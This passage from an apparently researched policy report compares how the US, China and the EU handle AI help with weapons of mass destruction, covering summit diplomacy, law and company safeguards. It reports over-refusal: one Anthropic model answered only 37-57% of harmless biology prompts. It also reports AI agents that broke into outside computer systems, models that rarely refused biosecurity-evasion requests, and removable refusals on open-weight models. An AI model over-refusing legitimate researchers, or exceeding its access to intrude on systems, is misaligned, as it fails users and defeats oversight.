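Xi visited the United States from 23 to 25 September. On the first day, Dario Amodei of Anthropic told the United Nations Security Council, on which both powers have permanent seats, that governments should begin with small agreements every country could accept. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that Amodei's example was a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. He proposed that governments then build systems to verify each other's commitments, and after that a global alert system.

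Trump and Xi started with the alerts instead. On 24 September, before they met, Trump posted that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", and that this was also China's position. "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" he added, meaning the Justice Department. A few hours later, Xi stood next to him and said that the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI development under human control.

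The two governments then published nearly identical sentences, which ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes together. They said they had established a dialogue to exchange views on "risks and benefits", would hold the next exchange by November, and would set up a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) carried the same three points. This passes the second step of the test, that rivals have agreed to the same text, but only for a dialogue and a channel.

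The main difference was the name. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", because Trump dislikes the word "artificial", and China called it the AI Dialogue. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) notes that the White House said the leaders had agreed to use Trump's term. China's own version didn't use it. The discrepancy is trivial, but it is a reason for caution when an American official reports an agreement that China has not published.

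China also published a separate account of the leaders' conversation. According to Lonergan, it wrote that the two countries could "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", and that AI must stay under human control. "Misuse and abuse" is the closest the Chinese wording comes to the weapons red line. The phrase could cover a terrorist who asks a model how to grow a pathogen, but it could equally cover fraud, deepfakes, speech that the Communist Party considers harmful, or things that the American government does with AI. The United States had itself used "misuse" in Geneva partly to complain about China.

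### Guardrails in Shenzhen

Bessent spoke about the dialogue again in November, to the National Committee on US-China Relations. According to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, he said that it should protect both countries from possible risks and prevent misunderstandings, and that either side should be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents.

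When EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) came out on 17 November, the next session was still to come, and neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days later, during a summit of Asian and Pacific economies. Neither Xinhua's account of that meeting nor Reuters' report of what Bessent said afterwards mentions a session of the dialogue, so they don't show whether officials held one.

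Xi called on both countries to "guard against security risks" from AI and to ensure it always remains under human control. Trump wanted closer cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence". Both remarks come from Xinhua's account, which Guangming Online republished as *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026). *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said, without giving details, that the two had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails". This was at least a change in tone from two months earlier, when he had said that the Justice Department was a sufficient guardrail.

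On 20 November Bessent described a more specific agreement to CNBC. He said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not have autonomy over "major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. Such an agreement would go well beyond the Lima sentence, because it would also cover conventional weapons. But Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks. Xi's call for human control is compatible with Bessent's account but far too general to confirm it.

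### The missing weapons

The table separates what both governments announced about AI at each leaders' meeting from what only one side is known to have reported.

| Leaders' meeting | Both governments | American officials | Chinese accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | – | – |
| Beijing, May 2026 | A dialogue on AI | The aim of keeping powerful models from non-state actors | No details of scope |
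| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue on risks and benefits, and a channel for incidents | The name "super intelligence" | Preventing "misuse and abuse", and keeping AI under human control |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | No matching words on AI | "Joint guardrails", and humans in military decisions | Guarding against security risks, and keeping AI under human control |

None of this wording mentions biological or chemical weapons. It mentions nuclear weapons once, in Lima, where the subject was who decides to use them. The leaders have not jointly published anything about AI helping anyone acquire any of these weapons.

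The two governments did discuss nuclear proliferation in Washington. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reports that both said Iran should honour its commitment not to develop nuclear weapons. In the same week, they published matching language on AI and shared a position on a possible new nuclear power, but they did not connect the two issues.

A missing sentence is weak evidence of disagreement. Officials may have discussed biological weapons at length in private, and Resolution 1540 already binds both governments to keep such weapons from terrorists. But if this is the limit rivals can most easily agree on, the omission needs explaining. The two countries' leaders met three times in seven months in 2026, with AI on the agenda and a ready-made proposal from Amodei before the Security Council, and they announced other things.

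### Why a warning line came first

The simplest explanation is probably that an incident channel requires less of both governments. To forbid weapons assistance, they would have to decide how much help is too much and which tests can measure it. A channel requires only two offices that can reach each other, and each government can decide for itself what to report. Lonergan points out that the dialogue and the channel would not restrain innovation on either side and have no enforcement or verification. She compares them to Cold War confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that helped rivals understand each other a little better and so made them less likely to blunder into a crisis.

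The channel could still be of some use against terrorists. Chan, in the Brookings collection, wanted an emergency line between the capitals, and the two governments have now promised one. If a Chinese company found that someone had used its model to plan an attack with a pathogen in an American city, a call from Beijing to Washington could save lives. But the company would have to notice the misuse and tell its government, which would have to be willing to admit that a Chinese model had helped. A cyberattack usually becomes apparent when it breaks something, but the first sign of a biological attack might be an ordinary-looking series of questions months earlier. If the attacker had downloaded an open-weight model, its maker would have no record of those questions.

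Trade and chips also took up much of the leaders' attention. Wu reports that in Washington they extended a tariff truce by two months and worked on reducing tariffs on roughly $30 billion of goods. According to Roytburg, one of Xi's main requests was that America loosen its controls on advanced chips. The Fudan centre had predicted in May that the AI dialogue would lean towards trade and export controls.

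The bargaining over chips has been difficult. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* reports that Trump signalled in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China. Months later the company had reportedly shipped none, because the Chinese authorities restricted purchases. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the American Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent. The two governments can still oppose bioterrorism, but these disputes leave the same officials less time and goodwill to work out how.

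China also objects to rules that Washington writes. Cai Cuihong, deputy director of the Fudan centre, wrote in May that exchanges on safety had to be reciprocal, and that China would not accept frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US". She warned against using security as an all-purpose excuse to restrict open-source models, cloud services or scientific exchange. A limit on weapons assistance could easily look like such an excuse if it came with American thresholds and tests, which would be most awkward to apply to China's open models. Other countries share this suspicion. Pakistan, a founding member of China's new international organisation for AI, told the Security Council in September that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology".

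American officials also have doubts, though they seldom say in public that they distrust China's motives in these talks. Bessent came closest in the interview where he announced the agreement on military decisions. He said American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using. Someone who believes this will probably see a faster American industry as a better safeguard than a Chinese promise. Trump has similarly resisted calls to slow AI development because he thinks it would help China catch up.

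The Chinese foreign ministry had also rejected such calls in mid-September, before the New York talks. Curi and Caputo report that it warned against "fear-mongering" when American companies proposed slowing down. The two governments' shared rejection of these calls made any limit on AI less likely.

### What specialists want from the talks

Chinese specialists published a good deal of advice around the Beijing summit, but few put AI help with weapons of mass destruction first. They don't speak for their government, though according to the newsletter that collected their views, such experts help shape the debate in China.

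Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University, came closest to a shared prohibition, but did not propose one. She named attacks by non-state actors in cybersecurity and biosecurity among the most pressing cross-border risks. She thought a "sweeping cooperation framework" was unrealistic, and suggested instead that the two countries exchange methods for testing AI, run joint or parallel exercises, agree on terminology and report incidents to each other.

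Sun Chenghao, who works at the same Tsinghua centre, would rather build on the Lima sentence. He wants other nuclear powers, such as Britain, France and Russia, to adopt it, and wants the United States and China to work out in more detail where AI creates risks in a nuclear crisis. His list of non-military topics includes biosecurity and terrorists' use of AI, along with loss of control, unreliable answers and deepfakes. He expects little openness soon about nuclear and other strategic forces because they are so sensitive, so he recommends that the two sides cooperate as far as possible in less sensitive areas. This argument favours the weapons red line, since keeping pathogens from terrorists is arguably one of those areas, as long as it doesn't involve questions about government laboratories.

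Cai's list of high-risk issues covers cyberattacks, fraud, loss of control over autonomous systems, the protection of critical infrastructure and red lines in nuclear command, but not biological weapons. An essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, one of the country's oldest foreign policy think tanks, mentions biology, but as one of several areas in which AI that escaped human control could cause trouble. That is a different danger from a terrorist getting help from a chatbot, and a rule about refusing requests would do little to prevent it.

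Sun and Cai also object to an arrangement limited to the United States and China. Cai wants AI governance to include developing countries, and Sun says cooperation should not lead to a "G2". European governments would presumably agree, since they are not part of these talks. A weapons red line announced by Trump and Xi would still be an agreement between only two of the three powers in the claim.

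American specialists mostly argue about whether talks are worthwhile. Chow quotes Jeannette Chu, a former export control official at the American embassy in Beijing, who values the talks because they show Washington where China is going with AI. She asked whether Americans wanted to cut themselves off from the ability to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". This candid argument may persuade hawks in Washington, but it also gives any Chinese official who reads it a good reason to say as little as possible, especially about what Chinese models can do in biology.

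Kelly, Mishra and Murphy wrote *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (2026) as the Washington summit was closing without a formal agreement on AI. As the title suggests, they want regular contact before an emergency. They had returned from discussions in China in April about loss of control convinced that there was a basis for structured talks.

The conservative Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) is more sceptical about the relationship as a whole. It found few major new deals in the Beijing summit and no change in the strategic competition, and it expects future meetings to manage tensions, test commitments and limit risks without resolving the core conflicts. Such a sceptic could accept a limit on AI help with weapons of mass destruction, since it would reduce a risk without changing the rivalry, but would want to know how anyone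 could test China's commitment. Americans can already test China's publicly available models, so the difficulty of verification is a weaker excuse for avoiding an agreement here than it is for nuclear command, where neither side will let the other inspect its systems.

### Miami

Trump and Xi plan to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. In July, Patrick (2026) reported in *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* that the United States had hollowed out the G20's agenda and regarded the summit largely as a setting for the two presidents to meet. Reuters expects them to deal with two issues they left unfinished in Shenzhen, the tariff cuts and the future of the truce.

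A sentence on AI and biological weapons would take little time at that meeting. The presidents could copy the form of the Lima statement and the substance of Resolution 1540, and leave thresholds, tests and open models to their officials. The agreement would be declaratory, but it would be the first time the two countries' leaders had jointly said that their duty to keep these weapons from terrorists applies to AI.

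## What do the United States, China and the European Union require at home?

Only the European Union has a law that makes developers of the most capable AI models assess and reduce risks such as help with weapons. American federal officials rely mainly on voluntary tests, though California requires large developers to publish how they deal with the danger. China's most detailed text on AI and weapons is non-binding guidance. The three powers describe nearly the same danger, but only the European Union clearly passes the third step of the test, which is whether each power has made the limit a duty at home.

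### Europe's AI Act and its code

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places extra duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which are roughly the most capable of the models that can do many different tasks. Under *Article 55*, a provider must test its model, including by having people try to make it misbehave, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against cyberattack.

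Weapons appear in the preamble rather than in the article. *Recital 110* lists several risks that international discussions had already identified, including that AI could lower the barriers to developing, acquiring or using chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A recital helps courts interpret a law but creates no duty of its own. The binding duty is to deal with systemic risks, and weapons assistance counts as one because it could foreseeably harm public health and security.

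A voluntary code that independent experts wrote for the Commission gives developers more precise instructions. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires every signatory to examine four risks: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The first includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" at any stage from design to use. This is much wider than the word "design" in the Beijing red lines, which Bengio also signed.

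The code requires a signatory to take the same steps for weapons as for the other three risks. The signatory first writes a framework that divides each risk into levels and describes the safeguards each level would require. Before releasing a model, it tests the model and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If not, it adds safeguards and assesses the model again.

Outside experts normally have to test the model too. They should get a version with as few safeguards as possible, and under the code, 20 business days is enough time for most tests. The testers have to try at least as hard to draw out dangerous abilities as a real attacker would. A company can skip the outside tests if the model is no riskier than one it has already assessed, or if it looked for qualified experts early enough and found none. The second exception could matter in biology, where few people know both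 how to test a model and how someone might make a pathogen.

The code doesn't specify how much help with a weapon is too much, a question the ministers in Seoul hoped to settle with shared thresholds. Instead, each company chooses its own levels, justifies them and gives an unredacted copy to the EU's AI Office, which can object.

### Which models does the European law cover?

The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. The provider may argue that the model is less capable than its size suggests. The Commission can also designate a smaller model if it is as capable as the most advanced ones.

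Open-weight models that pose systemic risk are not exempt from these duties. Offering a model for download in Europe counts as placing it on the market, so the law can apply to a Chinese company with no European office. On paper, the EU treats open models more strictly than the United States or China does.

The threshold may still miss some models that worry people. One possible example is Kimi K2.5, the Chinese model that MacCarthy and Schonander criticised for refusing bioweapons requests less reliably than American models. It uses about 32 billion parameters at each step, and its developer, Moonshot, trained it on roughly 30 trillion tokens, or fragments of text and images. Engineers estimate training operations with the formula *C* ≈ 6*ND*, where *N* is the number of parameters used at each step and *D* is the number of training tokens. For Kimi K2.5, this gives 6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (30 ×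 10¹²), or about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, before any later fine-tuning.

That is below the European threshold, so the law would not automatically treat Kimi K2.5 as a systemic risk unless the Commission designated it as one. Newer Chinese models may well be above the threshold. But the computing power used to train a model is a poor guide to whether it will refuse to help someone make a pathogen, especially as developers learn to train capable models with less.

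### Signatures and fines in Europe

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 organisations that have signed the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and France's Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Neither Meta nor any major Chinese developer is on the list. Companies that don't sign must still obey the law, and must use other adequate means to show the Commission that they do.

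The duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* explains that officials prefer to begin with technical talks. If those fail, they can demand documents, test a model themselves, order a company to reduce a risk, or have a model withdrawn. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million.

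The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Zhang Ying (2026), a legal commentator on the Chinese site Huxiu, says there were more than thirty recipients and notes that the Commission has not published the full list.

The best-known requests concern AI agents that broke into outside computer systems, not weapons. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called these cases the first test of the law's limits. The Commission's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). External evaluation and monitoring are also among the main protections against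 weapons assistance, so the companies' answers could be useful there.

Lawyers disagree about whether the law applied to those incidents. Zhang points out that the AI Act's definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and that at least one of the models involved in the incidents was still in testing. This gap matters less for preventing terrorism, since terrorists usually cannot use a model that its developer has not released. It matters more if somebody steals the model or an employee misuses it.

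### What Washington asks for

The federal government came closest to imposing a comparable duty under Joe Biden. His executive order of October 2023 made developers report safety tests on models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences, which is the clearest case of a government treating biology as a special danger. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

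The main federal statement on the subject since then is the AI Action Plan of July 2025. The plan acknowledges that AI could help malicious people make dangerous pathogens, but its strongest proposal applies to laboratories and DNA suppliers. Any institution that receives federal research money would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen both orders and customers, and the government would enforce this rather than rely on the institution's assurance. The plan also asks officials to help suppliers share information about suspicious customers.

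This is close to what American and Chinese biosecurity experts later agreed to in their unofficial statements. Europe is moving in a similar direction, and the Commission's draft Biotech Act of December 2025 would impose screening duties on DNA suppliers. But the American plan covers only federally funded buyers and doesn't bind anyone until an agency acts on it. An executive order of May 2025 had already given officials 90 days to revise the existing screening rules, and they missed the deadline.

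For AI models, the plan relies on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025. Under the plan, CAISI is to work with developers to evaluate the most advanced models for national security risks, including help with CBRN weapons and explosives. OpenAI and Anthropic first agreed to such tests in 2024. The tests are voluntary, and no federal statute appears to require a developer to test a model for weapons assistance or to withhold one that fails.

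The government can still put strong pressure on a company when it wants to. Anthropic said the government did so in June 2026 over foreigners' use of the company's strongest models. Outsiders cannot easily predict such pressure or check whether officials apply the same standard to the next company, so it gives Beijing and Brussels little assurance.

Older criminal law also covers part of the problem. Under a 1989 US federal statute, anyone who knowingly develops a biological weapon, or knowingly helps a foreign state or an organisation to do so, can go to prison for life. China's Biosecurity Law, in force since 2021, also forbids helping others develop or acquire biological weapons. But the American statute applies only to people who act knowingly, and a developer whose model helps a stranger build a weapon usually doesn't know it is happening.

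### California and the other states

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, is the most important American law on this subject, partly because many leading developers are based in the state. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold, and its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

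Those developers must publish a framework explaining how they deal with "catastrophic risk". This includes the risk that a model gives "expert-level assistance in the creation or release" of a CBRN weapon and so contributes to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. Information that is easy to find elsewhere in a similar form does not count, which makes this a rough version of an uplift test.

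California's SB 53 makes developers publish their safety rules and follow them, but it doesn't make them adopt any particular safeguard. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is small for a company with enough revenue to be covered by these rules. The damage to its reputation from a lawsuit by the state's attorney general would probably hurt it more.

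New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, with fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations. Zhang describes an Illinois measure that expressly covers developing a model as well as releasing it. Zhang thinks state rules still control what happens before release only indirectly, through assessments of how companies use models internally and through yearly outside audits.

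The states' authority to regulate AI is not secure. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. If the task force defeated California's law, the United States would lose its clearest legal requirement on AI help with weapons of mass destruction, even though the president and California's governor both oppose bioterrorism.

### China's advice on weapons knowledge

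China's main cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, and its computer emergency response centre published the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 on 15 September 2025. Both bodies answer to the internet regulator. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, call the framework's passage on weapons perhaps the government's most detailed acknowledgement that training a modern AI model inevitably includes knowledge with dangerous uses.

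The framework warns of losing control over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. According to the explanation quoted in Jiang (2025), *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, a China Daily article, models learn from very broad collections of text that may include the basics of such weapons, and some can also look up documents while they answer. "Extremists or terrorists" could therefore learn to design, make and use them. The framework adds missiles to the usual list, but the quoted passage does not mention radiological weapons.

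Their remedy is to keep sensitive material about these weapons out of the training data. The first version of the framework already said that developers must not train on it, according to DLA Piper's *China releases AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024). This suits China's open-weight models quite well, because a user can strip out a trained refusal, but it is harder to restore knowledge that a model never had. The scientists at the London dialogue recommended similar filtering for open-weight models.

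However, filtering the training data does not stop a model from looking up what was removed, a danger the authors themselves acknowledge. They also warn that open models make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones, but propose only that people examine more carefully how flaws spread between models. Sheehan and Singer find this unsatisfying, which seems fair, since the problem is deliberate misuse rather than an accidental flaw.

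Developers face no penalty for ignoring the framework, but China does have binding rules for companies that offer generative AI to its public. Since 2023, companies whose services could influence public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms, and officials can suspend a service that breaks the rules. Sheehan and Singer note, however, that China's binding AI rules have so far focused mainly on political content. A company can comply with these rules without testing whether its model helps a novice grow a pathogen.

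The industry's own promises are also general. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies signed safety commitments through an industry alliance, including promises to test their models for weaknesses and be more open about safety. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which began work in 2025, brings together existing research institutes and represents China in international discussions, but it isn't a regulator.

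China can turn guidance into rules faster than the United States usually does. The first framework came out in September 2024, and within four months TC260 had drafted a plan for accompanying technical standards. Standards for labelling AI-generated content were in effect by autumn 2025. Ten days after releasing the second framework, the committee invited organisations to help write a standard for grading AI risks. On 3 November 2026, the country's economic planning agency said that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, according to the Chinese news site ifeng.

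A new law could make the advice on weapons binding, but it could also leave weapons out. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) reports that TC260 mentioned AI help with chemical and biological weapons in a safety standard in 2024 and removed the reference from a later draft. The paper gives no reason for the change. The committee may have thought the subject belonged in a broader document, and the first framework appeared later that year.

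### The rules side by side

The table gives California its own column because its law has more force than the federal plan.

| | European Union | US federal government | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Danger named** | Lower barriers to CBRN weapons for malicious actors | Help with CBRN weapons and explosives; dangerous pathogens | "Expert-level assistance" with CBRN weapons | Terrorists learning to make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons |
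| **Legal force** | Binding duty on systemic risk; voluntary code names weapons | Plan and voluntary tests | Binding duty to publish a framework and follow it | Guidance |
| **Who must act** | Providers of the most capable models | Federally funded buyers of DNA, if agencies act | Developers with revenue above $500 million | Nobody is obliged to |
| **Trigger** | 10²⁵ operations, or designation | None for models | 10²⁶ operations | None for weapons |
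| **Who checks** | AI Office, and outside experts under the code | CAISI, if the company agrees | State officials receive reports; attorney general can sue | No dedicated check on weapons |
| **Maximum penalty** | €15 million or 3% of turnover; withdrawal of the model | None for developers | $1 million per violation | None under the framework |
| **Open-weight models** | Covered if they pose systemic risk | Encouraged; no special limit | Covered above the threshold | Risks acknowledged; no release limit |

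The powers agree most closely on whose weapons to worry about. China's framework names terrorists and extremists. The European law does not apply to systems that governments use only for military purposes, and California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes the lawful activities of the federal government. None of these rules would stop a nuclear power from using AI in its weapons laboratories. The Beijing scientists made no exception for governments, but no government has adopted their position.

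The three differ most in how they check models. Under the European code, an outsider should normally test a dangerous model before its release. California requires developers to explain how they use outside testers, but does not require them to use any. US federal testing is voluntary, and China has not yet set up a dedicated check for weapons knowledge in models. A developer could therefore release the same open-weight model after a serious biological test in one country but without one in another, and an attacker could download it from anywhere.

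### What two studies of the documents found

Siddiqui and colleagues made the most careful comparison of American and Chinese texts. They collected 44 documents in April 2024, 30 from China and 14 from the United States, and read them in the original languages. These included laws, official plans and standards, and company papers. They sorted 430 quotations by the risk or type of rule each described, then judged whether the two countries' views overlapped strongly, moderately or weakly.

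They found "quite strong" overlap on AI and CBRN weapons. Both countries' documents raised the subject, the American ones more often. It was part of a broader category of dangerous capabilities that also included cyberattacks, mass persuasion and models acting on their own. The two countries had less in common on those other capabilities, and the overlap for the whole category was only moderate.

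Two other risks scored higher than that category. The documents overlapped strongly on the need for AI to be reliable and for users to have enough information about how a system works. These are ordinary product standards, not red lines, but the overlap suggests that officials in the two countries think most alike about more ordinary problems than weapons of mass destruction.

The study also found that the two sides defined the danger somewhat differently. A Chinese state-linked institute tested models for hazardous chemicals under "content security", in the same group as gambling and pornography. Biden's order called for assessing how much AI might help defenders, and how much more a person could do with AI than with the internet alone, which is known as uplift. A model could pass a content test by refusing every question that mentions a nerve agent, then fail an uplift test because it answers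 a series of innocent-looking chemistry questions. Two governments could therefore both ban weapons assistance and still disagree about whether that model had broken the rule.

The evidence is now fairly old. Much of the American evidence came from Biden's order, Washington's most detailed rule, which Trump revoked before the study appeared. Both versions of China's framework came out after the researchers had collected their documents, so China has probably become more explicit about weapons since then. The researchers also left out state laws, so the study would not have captured California's influence. They resolved disagreements by discussion and did not publish a formal measure of how consistently they had classified the quotations.

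Schwab and colleagues looked beyond the two leading countries. They read the original legal and official texts of twenty jurisdictions, as they stood on 30 July 2026, for rules on assessing severe risks, evaluating models, prohibiting dangerous AI, and reporting serious incidents, and noted where they found none.

Sixteen of the twenty addressed at least three of these subjects. But outside the European Union, none legally required developers to evaluate their models, so none required them to test for weapons assistance, although the researchers list help with CBRN weapons among the dangers of general-purpose models. Nearly all the official bodies that evaluate AI in these places also lack the power to act on what they find. The European Union is therefore an exception among the jurisdictions without a leading developer too, and a new declaration on weapons would have little existing law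 to build on in most of them.

### Do parallel rules amount to agreement?

Sheehan recommends that each power make its own rules, which can stay in force even when the powers quarrel. Schwab and colleagues also conclude that governments can close gaps in their own laws before reaching a global agreement on which capabilities to forbid.

A government can also abandon a parallel rule without consulting anyone. Trump revoked Biden's order for domestic reasons, and the Chinese committee could drop its reference to chemical and biological weapons without explaining itself to the United States. Neither country had promised the other anything. By Downs and colleagues' measure, such rules have no depth of cooperation, because each power does only what it would have done alone.

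The rules are not completely independent, though. Europe's recital and code both draw on international discussions in their lists of dangers. Jiang quotes Hong Yanqing, a Chinese professor of cybersecurity, as saying that the second framework brought China closer to international norms. Sheehan and Singer nevertheless think it was written mainly for the officials and companies that write China's standards. If they are right, the passage on weapons is better evidence of what Chinese specialists fear, because they had less reason to write it to impress foreign readers.

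One power's law can also change what companies do elsewhere. Schwab and colleagues describe two opposing views of how far this goes. One is that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and just give European officials more paperwork. The other is that signatories will follow the European code worldwide, because its safety measures apply to the model itself and a separate version for each market would cost too much. The second view is more convincing for weapons assistance, because a company that has trained a model to refuse dangerous biological requests in Europe has little reason to remove the refusal in the United States.

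This helps most with American companies, because most of the leading ones have signed the code. It does much less to reassure the United States and China about each other. In the hypothetical game described earlier, each power guards its models only if it is confident enough that the other will. A published law with large fines should raise that confidence far more than a speech. But in the United States and China, which make nearly all the most capable models, the relevant rules are a voluntary US federal programme, a handful of state laws that the president wants to challenge, and Chinese guidance.

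The three powers could connect these rules with a fairly modest promise. Each would tell the other two before it weakened or dropped any rule on weapons assistance, and would explain how it tests for the danger. None would have to accept another's thresholds, and Washington and Beijing could use the incident channel they have already promised to set up.

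## Do AI developers keep to the line?

Most leading developers try to stop their models from helping with weapons of mass destruction, but some try much harder than others. Anthropic and OpenAI do best in most published comparisons. The leading Chinese open-weight models refuse many blatant requests, but anyone who downloads one can get round its refusals. International agreements seem to explain very little of what the companies do.

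### How companies try to prevent weapons assistance

A developer can remove hazardous material from the training data, train the model to refuse dangerous requests, and add separate filters for users' requests and the model's answers. It can also reserve the riskiest abilities for vetted customers and watch for suspicious accounts. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes how companies combine such measures so that one can catch what another misses. Even so, sophisticated attackers with ten attempts got past the safeguards about half the time.

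Safeguards cost money and irritate customers, so companies usually save the strictest ones for models that reach a capability threshold. Anthropic tests whether a model can help people with little expertise carry out the core steps of a biological threat, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). In May 2025 it put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached this threshold. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns for tighter AI rules, also found that Anthropic had not tested a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, for chemical risk. One of the most careful developers was therefore testing for only some of the weapons the red line covers.

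Developers' restrictions also affect customers with legitimate questions. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, has a set of 542 prompts that range from topics it wants developers to restrict to harmless biology that everyone should be able to ask about. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) shows that one Anthropic model answered only about 37 per cent of the harmless prompts in October and about 57 per cent in early November. A company that turns away that many legitimate biologists is sacrificing some of its product's usefulness, so it is doing more than declaring a policy.

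Outside testers can also get a company to change a model before release. OpenAI gave SecureBio early access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026. With the separate filters switched off, an early version rarely refused requests for help evading biosecurity screening. SecureBio reported its preliminary findings on 30 October, and OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every such request, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). The model went on sale on 17 November. The full product, with its filters on, had already refused these requests, so OpenAI was repairing a second layer of protection.

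### What companies promised in Seoul and in China

On 21 May 2024, the day before ministers issued their statement in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI from the United States, Mistral from France, and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, from China. Each promised to publish a framework defining the thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below those thresholds. This promise was firmer than the ministers', but each company could choose its own thresholds.

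The promise did lead companies to publish frameworks. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all did so in February 2025, around the time of the Paris summit, which was the deadline. Twelve companies published or updated frameworks in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues. Anthropic and OpenAI had already published theirs in 2023, so the Seoul commitments were mostly a promise by other companies to do the same.

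Z.ai or its head also signed the Beijing red lines and the Global Call. But the company published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, the open-weight model it released in June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

DeepSeek was one of seventeen Chinese companies that signed their own industry's vaguer commitments in December 2024. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral, the last two of which had signed in Seoul. The grades cover safety as a whole rather than weapons alone, but they suggest that signing commitments is a poor predictor of a developer's conduct, and that each of the three powers has at least one developer that takes safety lightly.

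DeepSeek has since commissioned an outside evaluation, Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). Concordia designed and ran the tests, its fee did not depend on the outcome, and DeepSeek had no right to review or veto the findings. DeepSeek can still decide not to pay for another evaluation, but it risked its reputation by accepting these terms, which few Chinese developers have done.

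### Which models refuse dangerous requests?

Concordia, a Chinese organisation that offers consulting on AI safety, also ran one of the broadest comparisons, covering models from fifteen American, Chinese and other developers. Its *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, on the third quarter of 2025, gives the share of models that refused most of the harmful prompts on three existing sets of questions.

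| Questions | Refused over 80% of harmful prompts | Weakest group |
|---|---|---|
| SciKnowEval (biology) | 40% of models | 35% of models refused fewer than half |
| SOSBench-Bio | 15% of models | 35% of models refused fewer than a fifth |
| SOSBench-Chem | 30% of models | 25% of models refused fewer than two-fifths |

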